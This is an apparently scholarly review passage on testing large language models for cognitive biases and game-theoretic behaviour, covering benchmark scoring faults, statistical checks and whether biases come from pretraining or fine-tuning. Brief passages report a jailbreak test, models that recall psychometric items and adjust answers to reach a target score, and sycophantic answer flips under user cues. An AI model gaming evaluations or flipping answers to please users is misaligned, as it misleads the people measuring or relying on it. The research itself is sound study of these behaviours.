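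Ordering the cheap dish may not be a sign of cooperative values either. The public goods game has the same conflict between self-interest and the good of the group, since players get back only a fifth of each token they contribute. GPT-4 Turbo looked selfish in that game, keeping almost all its tokens (a score of 89.2), but looked cooperative when choosing a dish, almost always ordering the cheap one (0.9). Huang and colleagues attribute both results to caution, which makes sense because both choices avoid spending.

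They also tested whether a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, would make GPT-4o more selfish. They conclude that it contributed less and ordered the costly dish more often. But its scores in the two games fell from 90.9 to 88.6 and from 10.7 to 7.5, and lower scores mean that it contributed more and ordered the costly dish less often. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

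One of their other tests does separate generosity from a misunderstanding of the rules. They set the multiplier in the public goods game to 0, so that contributed tokens disappeared. GPT-3.5 still contributed an average of 11.6 of its 20 tokens, almost exactly as many as when the multiplier was 2. Since these contributions helped nobody, its contributions in the normal game are weak evidence that it wanted to cooperate. GPT-4o contributed nothing when the multiplier was 0 and about 2 tokens when it was 2.

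### Where the scores depart from the equilibrium

In the auction, each player has a private valuation of the item, which is the most it is worth to that player. Bidding the full valuation guarantees a profit of zero, and bidding lower raises the profit but reduces the chance of winning. Suppose valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 200, and the nine other players each bid 90% of theirs. A bid of b then wins with a probability of (b/180)⁹, so the expected profit of a player with valuation v is

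(v − b) × (b/180)⁹

This is highest when 9(v − b) = b, or b = 0.9v. If everyone else bids 90% of their valuation, the best reply is to do the same, so this is the equilibrium for risk-neutral players.

The gamma-Bench score for the auction is the average of (v − b)/v, multiplied by 100, where v is the player's valuation and b is its bid. The rescaling in the paper's appendix doesn't adjust for the equilibrium. A player who follows the equilibrium therefore scores 10, while one who always bids zero scores 100 despite having almost no chance of winning. A version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023 bid 89.7% of its valuation on average, almost exactly the equilibrium, and scored 10.3. Llama-3.1-8B earned the top score of 37.1 by bidding only 63%. The prompt doesn't give the range of valuations, so the models couldn't have calculated the equilibrium before the first round, although the winning bids gave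 them some information later.

The El Farol Bar game has an equilibrium without randomness, although Huang and colleagues write that it has none. If exactly six players go, any of them would lose 5 by staying home, and any of the other four would lose 5 by going. That outcome scores 100. Ten players who each go with the recommended probability of 60% would average about 80, because the number who go often isn't six.

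Ten players who each decided by coin toss whether to go would average about 75. None of the 13 models did clearly better, and the best, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 75.7. GPT-3.5 averaged 68.7, and it went about half the time regardless of the bar's capacity. A model can therefore get a respectable score in this game without taking the rules into account.

This game is especially hard for ten copies of the same model, because if they all reason alike, they all go or all stay home. Llama-3.1-70B scored 64.2 with the normal amount of randomness in its output but only 6.7 with the randomness set to zero. Its copies evidently split into two groups more because of random sampling than because of strategy.

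Two other scoring rules are questionable. One is for the battle royale. Huang and colleagues describe a position where three players are left and the best move is to miss on purpose, so that the other two shoot at each other. A player who does this gets no credit, because the rule counts only shots at the most accurate opponent.

In the pirate game, the target proposal wins exactly five of the ten votes. The paper's rules treat that as approval, but the prompt only explains what happens when a majority accepts or rejects a proposal. A model that offers more coins to win a sixth vote may therefore have understood the prompt correctly. One GPT-3.5 pirate proposed keeping all 100 coins, and all nine others voted against it. That proposal is still worth 96% of the marks for a proposal, because it differs from the target by 8 coins in total.

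### Results for models from 2024

Gemini-1.5-Pro, then Google's leading model, had the highest overall score. The table shows five of the 13 models on five of the games.

| Model | Overall | Guessing | El Farol | Public goods | Diner's dilemma | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 69.8 | 95.4 | 37.2 | 100.0 | 35.9 | 26.9 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7 | 94.3 | 70.0 | 90.9 | 10.7 | 20.8 |
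| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.9 | 84.0 | 59.7 | 90.6 | 48.1 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 62.4 | 91.6 | 23.0 | 89.2 | 0.9 | 24.2 |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | 44.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 | 38.9 | 2.8 | 13.0 |

The leaderboard published by CUHK-ARISE covers only these 13 models, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Its overall ranking was never very informative, because it averages games with sound scoring rules and games without them. The results for individual games are more useful. For example, the stronger models were much better than GPT-3.5 at the guessing game and much less willing to contribute to the pot, but mostly no better at the El Farol Bar game.

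The scores also depend on the wording of the instructions. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the prompts four times and checked the rewrites by hand. GPT-3.5's score in the diner's dilemma ranged from 0.0 to 57.0 across the five wordings, compared with 0.0 to 6.5 across five runs of the original wording. This is a framing effect if the rewritten prompts describe the same game.

But rewriting can introduce errors. One version of the guessing game refers to the median of the chosen numbers, then calls it the average. This didn't visibly hurt GPT-3.5's performance, since it got its best score in that game with this version, but similar errors in other games could explain part of the variation.

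### Reacting to other players

Repeated games can show how a model responds to gains, losses and other players' behaviour, which a single question can't. When ten copies of GPT-3.5 divided the 100 coins, they started with fair bids of about 10 each. After receiving their coins, they asked for more, which pushed the total over 100, so everyone got nothing. They then lowered their bids, and the cycle repeated. In the El Farol Bar, most copies went in the first round, found the bar overcrowded and stayed home in the next.

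These swings are hard to interpret as a bias. Each copy may be putting too much weight on the latest result, as Huang and colleagues suggest when they write that GPT-3.5 bases its decisions mainly on the previous round. But ten copies that see the same result also tend to react in the same way, so a modest adjustment by each becomes a large swing for the group.

Replacing one copy with a player who follows a fixed strategy avoids part of this problem. When one player always bid 91 of the 100 coins, the nine copies of GPT-3.5 lowered their bids, as they should. When one player never contributed to the public pot, the copies contributed more, making up for the free-rider.

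Huang and colleagues also told GPT-4o what to expect from its opponents in the guessing game. When told that its opponents were smart and would always choose 0, it chose 0 from the first round. When told only that they were smart, it reached 0 within a few rounds. When told that they were stupid and would choose at random, it chose apparently random numbers too, although the best choice was about 33. GPT-4o could evidently play the equilibrium but could not work out the best reply to weaker players.

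Human groups tend to behave differently from these copies. In the public goods game, people typically contribute about half their tokens at first and less as the rounds go on. Teo compared human data with Qwen2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and found that the models' contributions stayed level or rose at every size. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end. But they didn't cut their contributions when Teo pointed out the final round, although they could no longer gain from the others' goodwill. Teo attributes this to models recalling a typical response to the kind of game instead of working through the rounds.

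### Newer models and later benchmarks

The largest recent study of this kind is Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. It covers 25 models and 38 games, including the guessing game, the diner's dilemma, the El Farol Bar and three types of auction. The models gave broadly similar results in games of coordination and strategic reasoning.

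The models differed widely in how often they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 1.5% of its choices and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 71.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play once.

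The players knew that the game would last ten rounds. People's cooperation usually falls to between 10% and 20% in the final round, but Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, as would a player who cooperated only to build a reputation. Neither pattern is clearly a bias. Opus 4.6 may value fairness or may not have worked out that the last round is different, and Affonso notes that the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

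Cooperation rates also depend on the opponents. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent had defected, so different opponents would have changed its average considerably. Affonso tested the nine leading models only against fixed strategies, with one trial of each combination, while the 16 mostly cheaper models also played each other. Some of the gap between large and small models from the same company could therefore come from their opponents. Opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated.

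Other benchmarks define good play differently. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) treats cooperation in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma as a form of collective rationality. Its version of the guessing game is much easier because it has only two players. The lower number is then always closer to two-thirds of the average, so 0 can never lose and the model doesn't need to predict its opponent. The prompt also asks the model to "act as a human player", and a model that obeyed might deliberately choose a number above 0.

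*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (November 2026) ranks models by their results against each other in ten games. This avoids having to choose a target strategy, but a ranking can't show whether a model departs from a norm, since all the models might make the same mistake.

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) report serious faults in their own benchmark. A limit on answer length caused some models to return nothing, and the software silently replaced the missing answers with fixed moves. These moves counted as the models' decisions, which invalidated the published profile of the Chinese model Kimi K2.

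The target for a bluffing game was wrong too. In this game, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The original target was to bluff 34% of the time. Pechon-Elkins and Chun solved the game they had actually run and found an equilibrium in which players with low numbers bluff two-thirds of the time.

Their corrected results include a test much closer to the matched prompts of earlier sections, in which they reworded the bluffing game and compared how often each model bluffed. Claude Haiku's rate stayed near 59%, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 8% to 65–67%. If the new wording left the rules and payoffs unchanged, GPT-4o-mini showed a large framing effect. Measuring it only required comparing the two versions, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of a target strategy.

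## Telling a bias from a fault in the test

Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that missing answers and a wrong target had distorted their own benchmark. Tests for cognitive bias also have faults, which can make a bias appear where there is none or hide a real one. Most faults leave a recognisable sign, and can usually be confirmed with a check that takes fairly little effort.

### Memorised questions

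Famous psychology problems appear in many books and web pages, often with their solutions, so a model may repeat an answer from its pretraining data. A large difference between its answers to the famous version and to a new version with the same logic is a sign of this.

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave 12 classic problems to GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It solved six, and on the other six it made mistakes that people also tend to make. For example, it failed all three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have tempting wrong answers. One asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but GPT-3 answered 10 cents.

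Small changes to the problems made these results look less meaningful. In one problem GPT-3 solved, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, while most people choose A and 4. But when Binz and Schulz listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K. When they changed the other question to say that the bat cost $1.00 more than "the bat", which makes no sense, it still answered 10 cents. Its correct answers and its human-like mistakes were both poor evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar problem.

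*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) used 200 new questions instead, 150 of them modelled on the Cognitive Reflection Test. A late version of GPT-3 got 5% of those 150 right and gave the tempting wrong answer to 80%. ChatGPT got 59% right with GPT-3.5 and 96% with GPT-4, compared with 38% for people.

New wording doesn't fully rule out memorisation, because these questions follow a few templates. One question in an earlier version of the paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), is how long 4 people take to tailor 4 jackets if 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7. Repeating the most frequent number in the question gives the right answer, 7 hours. After two solved examples of this type, GPT-3's accuracy on such questions rose from 2% to 92%. ChatGPT may have learned similar shortcuts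 in training without getting better at resisting tempting answers in general, and Hagendorff and colleagues accept that some models may have solved the questions "from memory".

The other 50 questions are better evidence because they don't follow a common template. Each contains a false assumption. For example, one question is about who designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, but the church is in Barcelona. GPT-3 identified the false assumption in 18% of the questions, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 in 74%, and ChatGPT with GPT-4 in 88%. When a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", the researchers restarted it and asked where the church was. If it couldn't answer correctly, they didn't count its first answer as a failure to spot the false assumption.

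Another way to detect memorisation is to change a detail that doesn't affect the logic. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) took a well-known puzzle about racing 25 horses and replaced the horses with other animals, such as bunnies. GPT-4 and Claude then solved it significantly less often. But *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a paper on whether language models have mental states, argues that a minor variation on a known task may still count as a known task. Writing problems with a new structure is therefore safer than changing the names in old ones.

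Direct tests for memorisation also need a control. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) describes a quiz in which GPT-6 Luna and Jev had to pick the original version of a text from several altered ones. Both did better than the 25% expected from guessing, but they did equally well on texts that had never been published, so they may have chosen the originals for their unaltered style rather than from memory.

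Models can also know how a test works. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) finds that 21 models could recall items from well-known psychological questionnaires, understood the scoring and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. (A model may even recognise an unfamiliar test as a test, which is a separate problem.)

### Answer habits

Some models favour the first option, a particular letter or the word "no", whatever the question. A tester can detect this by swapping the options, changing the labels or reversing the scale, because these models' answers change with the layout. A framing effect comes from how the question describes the outcomes, so it should persist through these changes.

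Presenting the options in both orders makes it easy to calculate how strongly a model favours one position. Zero-risk bias is a preference for eliminating one risk completely over preventing more harm in total. In one of Imperatrice and colleagues' tests, Jev chose the programme that prevented more harm in 99.6% of responses when it was listed second, but in only 65.6% when it was listed first. The average, 82.6%, estimates Jev's preference without the effect of order, and the difference, 34 points, measures that effect. A test with only one order would have found zero-risk bias in either 0.4% or 34.4% of responses, depending on which order it used.

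Swapping the order also distinguishes a preference for one position from random inconsistency. Sumita and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of texts in both orders. It chose the first text both times in 20.0% of pairs and the second text both times in 4.2%. Random choices would give 25% for each. GPT-3.5 therefore changed its answer when the order changed about half as often as random choices would, but in more than four-fifths of those cases it had chosen whichever text came first.

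BiasBuster's primacy test can't separate the effect of an option's position from the effect of its letter. Testers can separate the two by printing B above A in half of the prompts or by using other labels.

Yes/no questions need a similar design. Asking both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" gives the gap b described in the section on BiasBuster. To find its source, Huang also reversed the order in which the prompt listed "yes" and "no". If b₁ is the gap with "yes" listed first and b₂ the gap with "no" listed first, then

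pull of the word = (b₁ + b₂)/2

pull of the position = (b₁ − b₂)/2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, the pulls of −0.70 and −0.21 given earlier correspond to b₁ = −0.91 and b₂ = −0.49. The model favoured both "no" and the last option, so the two pulls added up when "no" came last and partly cancelled when it came first.

A model's response habits can affect its answers to neutral questions too. In Braun's English tests, GPT-4o accepted 42% to 43% of the claims whether the question used "agree" or "disagree". But when it had to choose between two options instead of answering yes or no, it chose the one that matched the claim 63% of the time. That option always came first, so a preference for first options could explain part of the difference. Without a test that swaps the order of the options, we can't treat 63% as GPT-4o's unbiased opinion.

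Avoiding yes/no answers altogether may be simpler. Huang had models rate each action and its alternative on scales of 0–10 and 0–100, and reversed the scale in half of the prompts. Changing the form of the rating question typically changed a model's estimated stance by 0.10 to 0.21, on a scale from −1 to 1, whereas yes/no questions produced gaps of up to 0.9. Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the answers. The classifiers agreed 99.3% of the time.

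### Constant answers

A model that rejects every applicant shows no gap between the "admit" and "reject" questions, so it looks unbiased. A rate close to 0% or 100% in both conditions is a sign of this fault. Echterhoff and colleagues put an asterisk beside such results when a model admits or rejects fewer than 1% of students, and describe them as failures to follow instructions. They mark Llama-2-7B's result this way because it rejected nearly every student under both questions. They also mark GPT-3.5 Turbo's result on a version of the gender test with sample answers in the prompt, where it rated only 0.5% of women and 0.5% of men as good at maths.

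The asterisks don't mark every case. With sample answers in the framing prompt, Llama-2-7B admitted 99.6% of students under one question and 100% under the other, but the 0.4-point gap has no asterisk.

A model that always gives the same answer can also look biased. In BiasBuster's anchoring test, a low score suggests bias, and any model that gives every student the same decision scores 0. Llama-2-7B scored exactly 0 in one version of that test.

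The problem is harder to spot when a model gives constant answers to some questions but not others. Huang uses a formula for the probability that a model gives a particular verdict:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is the model's stance on a dilemma, m is the push from the form of the question, and s is how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other. The plus sign applies to one form of the question and the minus sign to the other. Suppose m and s are both 0.1. If the model is undecided (θ = 0), the two forms give probabilities of 73% and 27%. If it has a firm view (θ = 0.8), both give more than 99.9%, so comparing them hardly shows the push, even though it is equally strong.

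Huang found that near-zero gaps can have different explanations. GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no gap, so it did resist that change of form. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and the formula suggests it had two large habits that offset each other. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive that the data couldn't show whether it resisted the change.

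Researchers should therefore report the rate in each condition as well as the gap between conditions, and include questions on which the model is nearly undecided. If the model returns probabilities, these can also help, as they did in Jev's sunk-cost test.

### Too few independent answers

The results of any test vary by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a rate p based on n independent answers, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 200 answers per condition and rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is

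√(0.5 × 0.5/200 + 0.5 × 0.5/200) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. As a rule of thumb, a gap should be at least twice its standard error to count as evidence, so a 2-point gap shows nothing. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 5,000 answers per condition. GPT-4's framing gap of 40.5 points is about nine times its standard error, so chance can't explain it.

Matched prompts allow a more sensitive analysis. Some students have much stronger profiles than others, and comparing each student's two results removes this variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, which works equally well for two versions of a prompt:

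SE² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two rates, and r is the correlation between the paired answers. If r is 0.5, the standard error in the example falls from 5 to 3.5 points.

For decisions with two possible answers, Jiang and colleagues use McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs where the answer changed. If n₁ pairs changed in one direction and n₂ in the other, then z = (n₁ − n₂)/√(n₁ + n₂), and a value above 2 or below −2 is unlikely to be chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated women as good at maths 8.5 percentage points more often than men, which would be a net difference of 17 students if there were 200 pairs. Without pairing, this gap is about 1.75 times its standard error. The published rates don't show how many ratings changed in each direction. If 21 changed in favour of women and 4 in favour of men, z is 3.4, which is strong evidence, but if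 the numbers were 60 and 43, z is only 1.7.

Repeating one question many times does not provide independent evidence about a bias. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes the noise in a model's answers from the noise in the choice of questions. Repetition reduces only the first. Jev's 15,000 responses to conjunction problems, for instance, covered only 30 problems. Jev was always right on eleven and always wrong on nine. The standard error of its 54% error rate would be 0.4 percentage points if all the responses were independent, but it is between 8 and 9 points when calculated from the 30 problems.

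The same applies to rewordings of one question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats each question and its paraphrases as a single unit when it estimates uncertainty. By that standard, Huang's 1.35 million responses cover at most 18 independent dilemmas.

Setting a model's randomness to zero doesn't solve the problem, because it can turn a 51% preference into a 100% one. Miller advises against it. These formulas also don't account for chance in training, which can give two training runs of the same model different biases.

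### Disputed norms

An otherwise sound test can be wrong to count a change of answer as bias if the supposedly irrelevant feature carries information. A sign of this problem is that a sensible person could defend the change. In Malberg and colleagues' anchoring test, for instance, the prompt asks whether a manager intends to allocate more than 87% of a budget. People seldom choose such figures at random, so a reader may infer that the asker considers a figure of that size plausible. Similarly, an option may be the default because it has worked well in the past, which would be a reason to choose it.

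The best reply is to label the number as random. Imperatrice and colleagues did this in their shoplifting test, where the number was the total of two dice, and Jev still gave longer sentences after high totals than after low ones. A higher roll would not justify a longer sentence, even if the roll seemed to matter because people rarely mention irrelevant facts.

A more informative test would have three versions: one without a number, one with a number that the user suggests, and one with the same number labelled as random. The shift in answers from the first version to the third would measure the bias, and any additional shift in the second might be a reasonable use of information. Researchers could test a default option the same way, by stating that a lottery chose it.

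Some disputes are harder to resolve, such as whether a model should correct every small mistake in a question or overlook some, as people do in conversation. Hagendorff and colleagues, who raise this issue, found that GPT-3 noticed 54% of invalid assumptions when told to check for them, up from 18%. Some of its errors without the instruction may have come from an unclear task, although the instruction could also have made it answer more carefully. In such cases, Dentella and colleagues are right that calling an answer biased requires choosing a norm, and researchers should state and defend their choice.

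### A checklist for bias scores

- Are the questions new in structure, or are they famous problems with new names and numbers?
- Did the researchers swap the options, vary the labels and ask both forms of each yes/no question?
- What was the rate in each condition? If both are near 0% or 100%, a small gap means little.
- How many independent questions are there, not counting repeats and rewordings?
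- Is the gap at least twice a standard error based on that number?
- Does the score show the direction of the shift? If not, it may count random inconsistency as bias.
- Could the changed feature carry useful information? If so, does the shift remain when the prompt labels it as random?

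## Tracing a bias to pretraining, fine-tuning or chance

Once a bias has passed these checks, researchers can look for its source. The usual hypothesis is that models inherit biases from human writing. One method is to test a model before and after fine-tuning. Another is to fine-tune two different models on the same data and see whether they end up with the same biases. The two methods have given results that seem to conflict, even when the same research group used both.

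### Before and after fine-tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested three base models (which have had only pretraining) and their fine-tuned versions for the certainty effect, belief bias and the decoy effect.

The certainty test uses the gambles from the section on risk. The treatment offers a sure $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000, and the control offers the same prizes at a quarter of those probabilities. The bias score is the share of treatment prompts on which the model takes the $3,000 option, minus the same share for control prompts. The researchers varied the wording and the amounts to produce 336 control prompts and 504 treatment prompts.

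The belief tests compare arguments about familiar things ("All diamonds are gems") with arguments of the same form about invented things ("All zint are thade"), separately for valid and invalid arguments. In the decoy tests, the target is the product that the decoy should make more attractive. These tests have two scores, one for targets that cost more than their rival and one for targets that cost less.

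| Model | Certainty | Belief, valid | Belief, invalid | Decoy, dearer target | Decoy, cheaper target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-002 (instruction tuning) | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| DaVinci-003 (RLHF as well) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 (instruction tuning) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
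| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct (instruction tuning) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

The certainty and belief scores rose with fine-tuning in all three families, although T5's rise on certainty was not statistically significant. The decoy scores were mixed. When the target was the more expensive product, Flan-T5's score fell to −0.18, but the model had chosen that product nearly 100% of the time without a decoy, so the score had almost no room to rise. DaVinci-003's high scores might be due to bias that RLHF added on top of instruction tuning, but OpenAI has not published enough about how it trained the two models to show that RLHF was the only relevant difference.

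A base model can also score near zero because it isn't answering the question. In the decoy tests, DaVinci almost always chose the last option, whatever it was, the constant-answer fault described in the previous section. Base models also tend to respond to a question with more questions. Itzhak and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities the base models gave to each permitted answer, but let the fine-tuned models write their choices. They accept that this difference may have affected the results, though a small check on the fine-tuned models suggested that the method made little difference.

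One result suggests that a base model can have a bias without showing it. The researchers put a few unrelated questions and answers before each prompt to demonstrate the format, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one. The base version of Mistral then scored 0.31 on the certainty effect instead of 0.03, about the same as Mistral-Instruct had scored without examples. Examples like these don't teach a preference for sure gains. The other base models stayed near zero, so this may be peculiar to Mistral. Still, the result shows why comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can establish when a bias becomes visible, but not that the fine-tuning data contained it.

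### Swapping the instruction data

In 2025, Itzhak and colleagues tried to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning with a method they call cross-tuning. They chose two base models with public instruction data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose official fine-tuned versions had opposite biases. On belief bias for valid arguments, for example, the official OLMo version scored −0.32 and the official T5 version scored 0.50. These models differed in both base model and instruction data, so either could have caused the contrast.

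The researchers then fine-tuned each base model separately on each set of instruction data. OLMo's own set, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between a user and an assistant. T5's set, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each combination with three random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of some weights. This gave 12 new models.

They tested every model for 32 biases: the 30 in Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, the certainty effect, and belief bias for valid arguments. Each model's 32 scores form a vector, which gives the coordinates of a point, so models with similar biases lie close together. Models that share an instruction dataset should cluster if biases come from that data, whereas models that share a pretrained base should cluster if biases come from pretraining.

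The silhouette score measures how well such a grouping fits. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other models in its group and b its average distance to the models in the other group. Its silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for the grouping is the average over all models. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means that a model is as close to the other group as to its own.

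| Grouping | Silhouette, 32 bias scores | Silhouette, 6,000 scenario scores |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 (significant) | 0.066 (significant) |
| By instruction data | 0.028 (not significant) | 0.034 (significant) |
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The right-hand column uses a separate score for each of the 200 scenarios behind the 30 benchmark biases. To test significance, the researchers shuffled the group labels 100 times and checked whether the real grouping beat at least 95% of the shuffled ones. They conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining and that instruction data adjusts them only slightly.

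Pretraining clearly had a larger effect than the instruction data, but both effects were small. On the 32 bias scores, models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average and models with different bases were 1.33 apart, so sharing a base brought two models only about 11% closer. With the more detailed scenario scores, the instruction data also had a detectable effect, about half as large by this measure.

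The results for belief bias support the claim about pretraining more strongly. All six OLMo models had negative scores, from −0.06 to −0.31, and all six T5 models had positive scores, from 0.06 to 0.11, regardless of which instruction data they were fine-tuned on.

### How much is chance

Some biases changed sign when only the random seed changed. Three OLMo models fine-tuned on the same Tulu-2 data scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status quo bias. Three T5 models fine-tuned on Flan scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 on the endowment effect, the tendency to value things more because one owns them. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the three runs in each set differed by at most about two percentage points.

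The variation between seeds was about as large as the scores, so Itzhak and colleagues understate it when they call it moderate. Across the four combinations of base model and data, the average standard deviation between seeds was 0.08 to 0.13, while the average absolute score was only 0.07 to 0.11.

The researchers published the scores of all 12 models, so we can split the variation in them by source, using squared differences from each bias's average. Roughly 20% of the variation is associated with the base model, 13% with the instruction data, 11% with particular combinations of the two, and 56% with the random seed. With so few training runs, we would expect about 7% for each of the first three sources by chance alone. Allowing for that, the base model seems to matter more than the instruction data, perhaps twice as much, but for any single bias in one model, chance may matter more than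 either.

Averaging over seeds removes some of this noise. For OLMo fine-tuned on its own data, the average scores correlated at 0.49 with those of the official fine-tuned version, and for T5 the correlation was 0.59. One set of scores accounts for only a quarter to a third of the variation in the other. On status quo bias, the official Flan-T5 scored 0.86, while the three new versions averaged 0.19. Such gaps reflect both the seeds and the training method, since the researchers trained the new models with fewer computing resources.

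If a comparison of one base model with one fine-tuned model shows a difference in bias, the same fine-tuning with another seed might have given a different result. The 2023 comparisons have this weakness because they used a single version of each model, but variation between seeds is unlikely to explain why certainty and belief scores rose in every family.

### What "pretraining" includes

The label "pretraining" covers several differences between OLMo and T5 besides the texts they learned from. T5 has 11 billion parameters and OLMo has 7 billion. T5 learned to fill in missing stretches of text, while OLMo learned to predict the next token. OLMo has a causal mask, whereas the part of T5 that processes the prompt attends in both directions. The fine-tuning settings also differed by base model, with about 5,500 training steps for OLMo and 16,000 for T5.

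Architecture alone can produce at least one bias, the primacy effect. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) describes networks trained from scratch to recall lists. A network that processes a list in order remembered the first items best and tended to start recalling from them. A T5 model trained on the same task showed no primacy effect and was about equally likely to start anywhere in the list. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) reports the effect in another type of network, also trained without human-written data. So if OLMo and T5 respond differently to the order of the options in a bias test, the difference could come from their architectures rather than their training data.

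The lighter fine-tuning probably also made the base models' influence on bias look larger. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They checked that the new models achieved at least 85% of the official versions' improvement on MMLU, but lighter fine-tuning still gives instruction data less opportunity to change a model's biases.

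A second comparison avoids some of these problems. Itzhak and colleagues took six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned, three based on Llama-2-7B and three on Mistral-7B. These two base models have much more similar architectures than OLMo and T5. Half of the six were fine-tuned on Tulu-2 and half on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Grouping the models by base again fitted better than grouping them by instruction data, with silhouette scores of 0.096 and 0.014 respectively.

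The researchers mark neither figure as significant, but with only six models, neither could have been. There are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so a random shuffle reproduces the true grouping one time in ten, and no grouping can beat 95% of shuffles. A more serious problem is that one group of developers made all three Mistral models and other developers made the Llama models, so the clusters could reflect the developers' training recipes as well as the base models.

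### Does fine-tuning reveal a latent bias?

On the three measures that Itzhak and colleagues used to choose their models, the base models showed almost no bias. OLMo scored between 0.00 and 0.04. T5 scored −0.03 and 0.03 on belief bias and 0.09 on the certainty effect, the only one of the six scores that differed significantly from zero. The researchers' claim that these biases originate in pretraining therefore depends on distinguishing observed bias, which appears in a model's answers, from latent bias, an internal disposition that may not show. They assume rather than show that pretraining creates the latent bias and that fine-tuning and chance affect how it appears.

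Their two studies could both be right if fine-tuning creates the bias but the base model determines its size and direction. Suppose two base models, A and B, each have a bias score of 0. After fine-tuning on either of two datasets, A scores 0.4 and B scores −0.2. A comparison before and after would trace the bias to fine-tuning, because neither model had it earlier. Cross-tuning would trace it to pretraining, because the final score depends on the base model and not on which dataset was used.

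Model A may have had a latent bias that fine-tuning made visible, as the Mistral result suggests. Or it may have had no such bias, and its weights happened to respond differently to the training. Cross-tuning gives the same result in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking inside the base model.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, tested a different set of biases in five base models and their fine-tuned versions. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a user's remark that the answer is C, an irrelevant fact or a fake earlier reply by the model. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue but, with it, gave the wrong answer it pointed to. The base version of Llama 3.1 flipped on 11 pairs of prompts and the fine-tuned version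 on about 5,950. In three other families, the base model flipped at most 4% as often as the fine-tuned one.

These counts have the same weakness as the earlier base scores, since a base model that always chose the same letter would never flip. Gupta and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the base models. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute from a text. The researchers fed the base model the prompts on which the fine-tuned model had flipped and those on which it had resisted, then tested whether the probe could tell the two kinds apart. As a control, they repeated the test without the cues, because a probe might succeed just by detecting hard questions.

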